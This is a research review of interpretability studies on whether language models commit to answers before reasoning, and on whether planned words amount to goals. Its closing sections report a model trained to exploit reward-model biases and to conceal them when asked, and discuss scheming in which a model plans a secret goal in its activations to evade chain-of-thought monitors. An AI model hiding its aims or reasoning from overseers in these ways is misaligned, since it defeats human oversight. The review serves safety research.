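A probe can succeed because a word is about to appear, which may also explain the rise at the end. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the next candidate that the reasoning would mention. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on artificial puzzles with several candidates. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, the second probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while the first found the final answer only 22%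 of the time, against 19% by chance. Accuracy for the final answer was also at chance 16 tokens before the model stated it in its conclusion, but reached 86% one token before.

But this explanation may not apply to Qwen3-8B. When Han and colleagues tested that model on MMLU with its reasoning mode on, their probe predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next mention. They had changed the model, the task and the type of probe at the same time, so they could not tell what reversed the result.

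### Uncertainty and openness to evidence

A probe that predicts a motivated answer before the reasoning might be detecting a commitment to the hinted option, or it might be detecting that the model is unsure of its own answer. Uncertainty could make the answer predictable before the model has committed to it, just as someone who knows which topics a student hasn't revised can predict which answers the student would copy from a neighbour before the student has decided anything.

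The probe may need even less information when it only has to separate motivated from aligned answers. In the ARC-Challenge example, it would be enough to detect that the model leans toward A, the answer it is about to abandon, while the hint names B.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing activations for the same question. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of how models represent errors, pairs contexts that differ only in one correct or incorrect value, so that a probe cannot succeed by learning which questions are hard. Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option, so their data would allow a similar comparison. If a model follows a hint for B but not one for C on the same question, the difficulty is the same. However, the probe could still detect that B is the more plausible wrong answer.

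Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, also compared the same problems with and without a hint, but looked at behaviour instead of activations. They had a small Qwen2.5 model solve 50 school maths problems, interrupted its reasoning at regular intervals and made it answer immediately. At least four of five forced answers typically matched the model's eventual answer after 3% of the reasoning when the prompt included the correct answer as a hint, and after 73% when it didn't. But the hint stayed in the prompt, so the model could copy it when forced to answer. The test therefore shows that the answer was available early, but doesn't show that the uninterrupted reasoning was heading toward it.

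A model might also treat the hint as evidence and reach its answer only after weighing it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that newer models partly do this. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 followed a wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that the user would not see their reply made little difference, which suggests that they are not deferring mainly to please the user.

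In open models, Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported deference to the user. This also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, though their other abilities stayed largely intact. The mechanism that lets a hint change an answer therefore seems to overlap with the one that lets any new information change it, and neither requires the model to commit to an answer early.

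### What an intervention would have to change

To show that the model settles on the hinted answer before it reasons, researchers would have to change that early choice without changing the hint. They could run the same question once with a hint for B and once with a hint for C, using a question where the model follows both hints. They would then copy the activations at the last token of the prompt from the C run into the B run, leaving the activations at the hint unchanged.

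If the model then argued for C while its prompt still named B, the copied activations would carry a choice that guides the reasoning. If it still argued for B, it would probably be using the hint in the prompt as it wrote. Ma and Rui's couplet experiments separated the line break from the rhyming word before it in much the same way.

A changed final answer would not show that the intervention affected the reasoning steps, because the intervention might bias only the answer. To test the steps, researchers could give the new reasoning to a fresh copy of the model, without the hint or the final answer, and check whether the copy chooses C more often than it does when given the original reasoning. This would correspond to Maar and colleagues' regeneration test for rhymes.

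Steering along the direction that a probe uses to predict motivated answers would be less informative. If steering made the model resist hints, the direction might represent the model's confidence in its own answer. The researchers would need a direction that moves the model from one hinted option to another. They would also have to apply it only before the reasoning, because steering at every token could change the final answer directly.

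Random directions would again serve as a control, as in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which steers answers to questions without hints. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) adds comparisons with the model's own activations and with steering at the natural strength of those activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not intervene, and they leave open whether the features their probes rely on help cause motivated reasoning.

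## 2026: is the answer settled before the reasoning when there is no hint?

Most questions don't include a hinted answer. If a model commits to an answer before it reasons about such a question, that answer has to come from its first reading of the prompt. Six studies from 2026 looked for such commitments. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the tasks were very different and partly because researchers can sometimes predict an answer that the model hasn't settled on.

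### Yes-or-no questions

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, from March, tests five small instruction-trained models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything. They took the difference between the average activations for questions that the model went on to answer with yes and with no:

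$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no}}$$

To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely the model's activations at the colon aligned with *w*. The table compares how well this probe worked with how much reasoning helped the models.

| Task | AUC of the probe in the five models | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 99% to 100% | 1 point |
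| Is the action socially acceptable? | 99% to 100% | none |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 81% to 96% | 9 points |
| Does the statement follow from the premises? | 69% to 88% | 10 points |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. On those questions, the models apparently work out much of the answer while they write.

The models often didn't need the reasoning. When the researchers replaced it with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But the early answers were easy to overturn. When the researchers substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms.

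The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of *w* at every token of the response. In every model and task, this reversed the answer more often than adding a random direction of the same size. The reasoning often changed too. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer.

GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, classified a random sample of 200 responses that steering had made wrong. It judged that 47 reached the new answer from false premises, while 40 had true premises but an answer that didn't follow from them. Another 108 had both faults, and it found no fault in the other five. Only the first group clearly looks like reasoning composed to support an answer. The responses with both faults could also come from a model that the steering had disrupted.

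The steering also continued through the final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly. This would explain the responses in which correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer. The experiment shows that the direction *w* influences the answer, but not that the model relies on what *w* represents at the colon. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, steering had almost no effect beyond that of a random direction, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 90%.

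The researchers think *w* represents general concepts such as "implausible" or "anachronistic" rather than a choice between yes and no. One question describes a man who speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model that recognises the anachronism as it reads the sentence already has the information a probe needs to predict "yes".

### Whether to call a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool. They gave two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a user's request and a list of tools, such as a weather service. Each model reasoned before it called a tool or replied without one.

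A linear probe predicted this decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 90% for both models on both benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Its predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. Predictions from before the reasoning and from its end agreed more than 80% of the time.

Much of this success may come from the prompt. Some prompts listed no tools, and others listed only tools that didn't suit the request. A probe that detected either case could predict that the model wouldn't call a tool, even if the model hadn't yet decided.

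The researchers also steered the models toward or away from calling a tool, using 100 examples for each direction. The table shows how often the decision changed at the strongest steering setting with reasoning on.

| Model and benchmark | Steering prevented a call | Steering induced a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
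| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The researchers report that steering changed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none, so the effect is specific to tool calls.

In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want to use the volume control and set the volume to 100.

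GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how steering had changed each response. Of the 161 tool calls induced by steering on which they agreed, 108 involved invented facts, settings or intentions that supported the call. In another 48, the model had noticed a problem and dismissed it on weak grounds. Of the 88 prevented calls on which the judges agreed, only 4 involved invented support, while 61 involved long hesitation or changes of mind. The claim that models justify the new decision therefore applies mainly to induced calls. Doubt may be enough to stop a model from using a suitable tool, without the kind of reason it needs to use an unsuitable one.

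As in the yes-or-no experiment, the researchers steered the model throughout its response. The vector could have affected the reasoning and the decision separately, so a justification in the text doesn't show that the decision came first. The same steering changed Qwen's decisions less often in every comparison when reasoning was switched off. Some of the effect may therefore build up during the reasoning, but the steering also had more tokens to act on when the model reasoned.

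### Asking for the answer after every sentence

Researchers can also interrupt a model and ask what it would answer at that point. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this before the reasoning began and after each sentence. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

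These averages combine four tasks that gave very different results. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same at every interruption. Even a brief change counts as a change in the table, but the 32% figure appears to leave brief changes out.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS 20B, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool from a list | 98% | 87% |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | 59% | 56% |
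| Write a search query | 54% | 75% |
| Solve a maths problem, usually with a number as the answer | 19% | 10% |

"Decide early" fairly describes the tool choices but not the maths problems, because Qwen's answer changed at least once in about four out of five of them. Even so, Qwen wrote about 43% of its maths reasoning after its answer last changed.

### A car wash 100 metres away

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, examined one question that models often get wrong. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses and driving in 10. Allowing responses of up to 4,096 tokens hardly helped, though nine of the ten correct answers came with reasoning switched on.

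In one response, the model compared walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly considered that the car might already be near the car wash, but didn't settle where the car was. Each consideration was sensible, but the model never addressed the fact that decides the question.

Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Jo asked it whether the model's answer would be "walk" or "drive". Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% of the time for activations from unrelated texts.

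This is evidence that the model leaned toward "walk" before stating it, but not that it committed before any reasoning, because when the model reasoned first, the position just before the recommendation came after that reasoning. At the very start of the response, the oracle's answer was "walk" for 6 of the 16 responses (38%) that later recommended walking. With so few cases, the difference from 17% could easily be chance.

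The oracle also output "walk" for five of the six responses in which the model went on to recommend driving. If it had been detecting a final decision, it should have output "drive". The result is consistent with the model having a default answer that it occasionally overrides. The oracle was also sensitive to wording. Even when its input included the start of the model's recommendation to walk, it identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked an open question, compared with 11 when the question named both options.

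### School maths problems stopped early

The clearest evidence against early commitment comes from arithmetic. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had two Qwen 2.5 models solve 200 word problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and stopped each solution after every step to make the model answer immediately.

| Steps written before answering | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
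| Correct answers, 3B model | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Correct answers, 7B model | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

After the first step, the models could answer only about 4% of the problems they eventually solved. In another test, Garcia supplied the opening steps of a correct solution. Accuracy rose from 2% with no steps to 27% with two, 77% with four and 99% with the full solution.

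On these problems, the models were not writing toward a number they already had. The test measured only whether they could give the exact answer immediately, so they may still have chosen a method at the start or known roughly how large the answer would be.

### The final answer and the next candidate

Han and colleagues also probed Qwen3.5-4B before it began to reason about their artificial puzzles. They gave the candidates identical roles and random positions so that no superficial clue would identify the answer. The model solved 98.7% of the puzzles after writing out its reasoning. A probe applied before the reasoning identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% by chance.

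During the reasoning, a probe for the final answer could succeed merely because the model is about to write that answer, which is why the researchers also trained one for the next candidate. They compared how far each exceeded chance just before the model first named a wrong candidate, with the correct one still unmentioned:

$$\Delta = (\text{acc}_{\text{next}} - \text{chance}_{\text{next}}) - (\text{acc}_{\text{final}} - \text{chance}_{\text{final}})$$

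The two levels of chance differ because the next candidate at these positions is always a wrong one, which leaves one fewer possibility. For Qwen3.5-4B, the result was

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

The gap was also large in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.58.

The researchers checked that the probe could detect a final answer if one was present. When they added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the activations at only a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 32%. Larger probes were no better at predicting the answer before the reasoning began. The largest was right on 96% of the puzzles it was trained on, but no probe exceeded 19.3% on new ones. These checks don't rule out an answer stored in a different form from the artificial signal.

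In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the model's activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention.

In Qwen3-8B on the MMLU exam, the model's final answer was easier to predict than the option it would mention next. Even before the model had referred to any option by letter, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 40 percentage points. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it must have been detecting something about what the model would say, and not only which option was correct.

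### Recall and calculation

Models often settle on an answer early when they judge a sentence, choose between tools or answer general knowledge questions, but rarely when they solve puzzles or do multi-step arithmetic. The type of task could explain this difference, but the studies also used different models and methods. The best evidence comes from comparing tasks using the same models and methods, as Datta and colleagues did.

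Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did so with two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions, and a version of MMLU. Both benchmarks offer four options per question, so the answer format can't explain a difference between the two benchmarks.

At each point in the reasoning, the researchers predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by having a second model predict it from the text so far. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate near the start, long before the second model's predictions were. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started close to chance and improved together.

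They measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader improved. A value near zero means the written reasoning and the activations became informative at about the same rate. In R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the type of question mattered less in that model.

Whether the answer is settled early seems to depend mainly on whether the model can answer without writing anything down. This varies with the model as well as the question. On the same MMLU questions, a probe could predict R1's answer early, but for the smallest model derived from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning. Logical deduction questions in the March study had yes-or-no answers, but those answers were the hardest to predict because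 the models had to combine several premises.

Studies of problems that need calculation or search also find that models commit later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed to a correct answer only if it never gives a wrong one when interrupted later. In arithmetic, most commitments came near the end of the reasoning. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) covers problems with several valid solutions. The researchers restarted responses from different points and checked how often the new continuations reached the original solution. In the typical response, they did so 90% of the time only after 40% to 80% of the reasoning, depending on the model and problem size.

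*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's confidence in its answer rises abruptly rather than gradually. The researchers interrupted three open models after each sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and science problems. In GPT-OSS 20B, one sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as any other. Depending on the problem set, this sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in Google's Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% of the way through in GPT-OSS. The study excluded problems that a model could already answer without reasoning, so its results leave out the earliest commitments.

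### A decodable answer and a decision

An answer that a probe can predict from a model's early representation is a decision only if the model's later computation uses that representation to reach the answer. A model may choose the same tool before and after reasoning because the choice is easy, without relying on its first choice.

Interrupting a model measures the chance that its answer would be correct if it stopped there. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates this from the chance that its eventual answer will be correct. Halfway through a long sum, a model may be unable to give the total but still be very likely to reach it. A probe could then predict success before the model has an answer.

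Conversely, a model that can answer immediately may still change its answer. The models that gave up their correct answers about anachronisms had those answers from the start, but wrong reasoning could still overturn them, so the early answers were at most a weak commitment.

The rhyme experiments changed the planned rhyme at the line break and then let the model write without further interference. None of these studies did the same with an early answer before the reasoning.

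### What a reader can learn from the reasoning

Reasoning written after a model commits to an answer can still be sound, just as a mathematician can be convinced of a theorem long before finding a valid proof. Readers can tell whether the answer is correct by checking the steps, regardless of when the model settled on the answer. But they have to check the steps independently, because an invented step can look like any other, as did the cosine that Claude 3.5 Haiku made up to fit a hint.

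Models may also use later reasoning to check an early answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents typically settled on an action around the middle of their reasoning, after changing their preference six times on average. After they settled, words related to checking were 3.73 times as frequent as before. Scalena and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS 20B often expressed doubt or rechecked its work after its answer had stabilised. They think this part of the reasoning has little or no influence on the answer.

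That conclusion may be too strong, because a real check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged. To tell whether a model is checking, researchers would have to introduce a mistake and see whether the model detects it.

Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS's solutions to competition maths problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers that came after the answer had stabilised, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases, compared with 61% when they altered numbers up to that point. The comparison isn't quite even, because the model could still read all of its original earlier working in the first case but had only the altered working in the second. Altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of cases, so the later text still had some effect.

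Some expressions of doubt do accompany real changes. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where their probes also detected a large shift in the predicted answer. However, the shift didn't consistently happen at the same step as the expression of doubt, so a word like "wait" doesn't reliably mark when the predicted answer changed.

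The reasoning is least reliable as an account of what caused the answer. When Qwen set the volume to 100 for a user who wanted to hear "Baby Shark", its reasoning cited the user's possible intentions. Its decision had actually changed because the researchers added a vector to its activations, which nothing in the text revealed. Although the intervention was artificial, it shows that a model can write an ordinary-looking justification for a decision that has another cause.

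Reasoning may also matter even when editing it doesn't change the answer. Garcia gave models finished solutions with correct steps but a wrong final line. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated the wrong answer every time, the 3B model 63% of the time, and the 32B model 1% of the time. Smaller models may just copy the last line. In that case, altering an earlier step has little effect, even if the model needed that step to work out the answer when it first wrote the solution.

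A more direct test is to ask the same question again and require an immediate answer. If the model usually gives the same answer, it probably didn't need the written reasoning, though the reasoning may still be a good argument. If the model is usually wrong without the reasoning but right with it, the reasoning probably contributed to the answer. Even then, the reasoning may be incomplete, and a reader can't tell from it which of the stated reasons made the difference.

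## 2025 and 2026: is a planned word a goal?

Lindsey and colleagues describe the planned rhyme in the carrot couplet as a goal. In their discussion of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they write that models think ahead about future goal states and "use these goal representations internally to select for goal-maximizing behavior". The claim interests AI safety researchers because a model that pursued goals without writing them down would be hard to supervise.

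### The steps from a word to a goal

The argument builds on the rhyme experiments:

1. Before the second line exists, features for "rabbit" are active at the line break.
2. Changing those features changes the word that ends the line.
3. It also changes earlier words, so that the line leads up to the new ending.
4. The model therefore represents an outcome and uses that representation to choose the steps toward it, which is what it means to have a goal.

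The interventions support the first three steps, at least for this couplet. The fourth depends on what counts as a goal.

The phrase "goal-maximizing" also claims more than the experiments show. Taken literally, it would mean that the model chooses the words *m* before the ending that make the ending most likely:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m P(\text{rabbit} \mid m)$$

Lindsey and colleagues did not compare Claude's lines with alternatives in this way, and some of the lines lead up to their endings poorly. The results support the weaker claim that planning an ending makes Claude more likely to use words that suit it.

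A feature can also be active without being a goal. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, the system could believe it, want it or merely suppose it. Claude's "rabbit" features seem to represent the word in any text, so they could be a goal only because of how the model uses them at the line break.

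According to one principle that Chalmers discusses, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. When researchers injected a word at the line break, Claude usually wrote toward it, which fits this principle.

The activations at the line break could also represent a belief, such as an expectation that the next line ends in "rabbit". A model that has learned to continue text would then favour words that usually come before that ending. A person who expects rain behaves differently from one who wants it, but a system that writes the text it predicts could produce the same line whether the activations represent an expectation or a goal, and changing those activations would change the line in either case.

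Chalmers accepts a much weaker sense of "goal", in which even a thermostat plausibly has one, such as keeping a room at 70 degrees. A planned rhyme easily qualifies as a goal in this sense. It is harder to say whether a planned rhyme resembles the goals people attribute to one another.

### Published tests for goals

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for attributing goals to AI agents. But philosophers and psychologists have proposed several criteria, which together suggest that a goal in the stronger sense should last beyond one task, allow different means to the same end, persist when the first route is blocked, and not depend on an immediate cue.

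Abel and Ho (2026) emphasise flexibility in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Goals direct behaviour rationally and combine with other goals and new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured will train differently from someone who only wants to run it, and will start stretching after learning that it helps. Abel and Ho do not present these properties as necessary and sufficient conditions.

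Flexibility also distinguishes goals from habits. In one kind of experiment, a rat learns where to find water in a maze, and researchers then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old location, they take this as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, the behaviour is probably a habit.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether a model's behaviour is stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. They consider instability perhaps the most serious objection, because a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, and this makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means.

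Tests of human motivation often measure persistence. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) cites one that records how long people keep trying to solve anagrams, some of which have no solution. The paper itself measures how far a language model uses its relevant abilities toward a given goal, so that a lack of skill does not count as a lack of effort.

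### How the planned rhyme compares

Claude reached the same injected word through different lines, which counts in favour of calling the word a goal. With "rabbit" injected, it ended a line about moonlight with "a lone white rabbit" and a line about boxes of books with "pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". The second line also fits the word to the poem's topic, a simple case of the flexibility that Abel and Ho describe.

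The four successful lines that Lindsey and colleagues list for each word are not very varied. Three of the four "rabbit" lines introduce the animal with "like a", and three of the four "green" lines end in a pair of adjectives, such as "wet and green". Claude may have a few stock ways to end a line with an animal or a colour, but eight selected examples are too few to tell.

The rhyme experiments did not test whether the model would still reach its planned word if its first way of getting there were blocked. Suppressing "rabbit" made Claude write toward "habit", but that changed the planned word instead of blocking the way to it. A better test would be to leave "rabbit" active at the line break, force the line to begin with words that suit "habit", and check whether the model still ends the line with "rabbit".

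Hanna and Ameisen ran the closest existing test. Their steered Qwen-3 models reached a new rhyme about equally often from the original line and from the steered one. However, only the last word of the line was missing, so the models did not have to find another way to reach the rhyme.

Arghal and colleagues tested an agent that ran on GPT-OSS 20B and had to cross a grid to a goal square. In one version, a door blocked its route and the agent needed a key to open it. The agent collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

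When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Of its moves that did not follow a shortest path, 75% took it toward the key. The agent was somewhat attracted to keys, but the drop from 100% to 17% suggests that it usually fetched the key because it needed to open the door. Unlike a model that plans a rhyme, this agent had a prompt that stated the goal and explained the key and door, and it could reason in writing.

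The planned rhyme is least like a goal in its persistence. The planned-word features are active only at the line break and guide a single line. They also depend on an immediate cue, the sound of "grab it", so a different first line would require different words.

Other apparent goals of language models also begin with a cue. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails. The agents' goals come from the user's prompt and end with the session. One could argue that each session produces a separate agent with its own desires. That would allow for short-lived goals, but a planned rhyme does not last even a whole session.

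The "green" injection is evidence about both the role of the cue and whether a planned word is a goal or a habit. "Green" does not rhyme with "grab it", so Claude can write toward a word that the first line did not cue. But if Claude's goal was a rhyming couplet, it should have dropped "green". Instead it behaved more like a rat that keeps going, out of habit, to where the water used to be. The steering may have been too strong for Claude to overcome. If it wasn't, the result suggests that Claude writes toward whatever ending is active at the line break and does little to check whether that ending still suits the poem.

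### Whether a goal can be measured at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because the same behaviour can fit many descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Claude's goal could similarly be the word "rabbit", the animal, a rhyme for "grab it", or a good poem.

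Interventions can narrow down these possibilities, though they have not established a single correct description. The "green" lines suggest that the target need not be a rhyme, and the "timid hare" line suggests that it was sometimes the animal rather than the word.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that networks do not directly encode goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

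This is only weak evidence about the rhyme experiments. The classifiers had to find a pattern shared by many separately trained networks, whereas Lindsey and colleagues studied features within one model and tested their effects. The objection matters more for building a general detector of goals, because two models could pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms.

### Separate circuits for separate kinds of planning

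Hanna and Ameisen also call a planned word a goal, but they don't think the planning they found is a general ability. In their view, models learn to plan piecemeal, with different circuits for different tasks. Whether a model plans on a given task depends on its capacity, how complex and common the task is, and how much planning reduces the training loss. A small model might learn to anticipate a noun when it chooses between "a" and "an", but have no capacity left to learn to write a line of verse toward a planned rhyme.

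In the successful circuits, features for the planned word often act through other features, as those for "accountant" did to influence "an". But those other features differ between tasks, so a model that can choose the right article can't necessarily write a couplet.

Another example from Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this view. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that asked the model to combine the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb". Although Claude could represent "rabbit" a line in advance, the attribution graph showed no sign that it represented "bomb" as a whole before writing it. The model seems to have worked out the letters separately, and each contributed to the output. The graph may have missed something, but the example suggests that a model that plans in verse does not necessarily plan in other tasks.

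If models plan in some tasks but not others, a planned rhyme is little evidence that a model can plan to deceive its users. For the same reason, a lack of planning in one task is little reassurance that the model doesn't plan in another, especially one where training rewards planning.

### Why planning could help a model scheme

Hanna and Ameisen connect their work to scheming, in which a model works toward a secret goal. Researchers have induced scheming in tests and caught it by reading the models' chains of thought. A model that could plan the same actions entirely in its activations would leave no written evidence for a monitor to find.

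They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they do not claim that these models can scheme this way. They are concerned because the ability grew with model size. They also suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may encourage planning more than training on finished text does, because the model must continue from its own words and a badly chosen early word can spoil what follows. They did not test this idea.

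Hidden goals would be harder to trace than rhymes, because there may be no single word to work back from. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the action, then trace which features contributed to it. Few researchers have tried this, and large open models often lack the necessary transcoders.

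### A model that favours biased graders

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model with a more lasting aim. Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues had trained it to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional study that claimed to find these biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

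The researchers then trained the model to act on some of the biases, which also made it more likely to act on the others and on new ones described in a prompt. The training penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal them when asked.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found one that represented the biases in the fictional study. They tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active in all 100 when each was formatted as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, but without that format it was active in only one, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and at most 3% of the texts without that format.

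The researchers then suppressed the bias features in particular responses. In one, the model had written a one-line poem and was about to add a verse about it. In another, it had listed some top law schools and was about to add unrelated advice.

| Behaviour | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 if they witness a crime | 42% | 6% |
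| Encouraging the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

The model was trained directly to encourage voting, but not to add the verse or the advice about 9-1-1. The features therefore contribute to behaviour that the model was not directly trained to produce. The figures for the law school question come from only 50 responses, but the drops are too large to be chance.

### What the lasting aim has that a rhyme lacks

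The aim of pleasing biased reward models meets more of the requirements for a goal than a planned rhyme does. It persists across conversations and leads to different behaviours in different contexts. The model can also apply it to newly described biases, much as Abel and Ho's runner adds stretching to a training plan. The aim still depends on the dialogue format as a cue, but that format is present whenever the model acts as an assistant.

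Constant activity alone would not establish a goal, because the feature could represent a belief that reward models have these biases. The suppression results show that the model uses this information to choose what to write, and its response to new biases suggests a general strategy of pleasing reward models. But the researchers created this aim and knew what to look for. They do not settle whether their methods could find subtler goals that no training document describes.

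Some of the behaviour is also closer to a habit. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed to this answer, but features for other ingredients, such as herbs, contributed more. The model had been trained to add chocolate to recipes and apparently learned a direct association as well as the general strategy. Steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the aim had some influence.

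A version of the rat test could distinguish a flexible goal from a habit. Researchers could tell the model that reward models no longer prefer chocolate. If it stopped recommending chocolate but still followed other biases, it would be acting on a flexible goal. If it kept recommending chocolate, habit would be the better explanation.

None of the examples shows the model using backward planning to pursue its aim. In the attribution graph for the extra verse, features for the dialogue format activate the bias features. The bias features and features for poetry together activate features for adding something to a finished text, which lead the model to write "And now". The graph does not show the model representing a later word or verse and using it to choose earlier ones.

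The response about law schools has the same limitation. The attribution graph starts after the list is complete, when the model is about to change the subject. The model may have chosen to add the advice only at that point, in which case the advice had no effect on the list.

Researchers have therefore found a secret aim and backward planning separately, in different models. The scheming that concerns Hanna and Ameisen would combine the two. Researchers could look for that combination by suppressing the bias features only while the model writes the list, then letting it continue normally. If the list changed so that the later advice followed less naturally, the model had probably been preparing for that advice. If only the advice changed, the bias features would have influenced a later choice without shaping the steps toward it.
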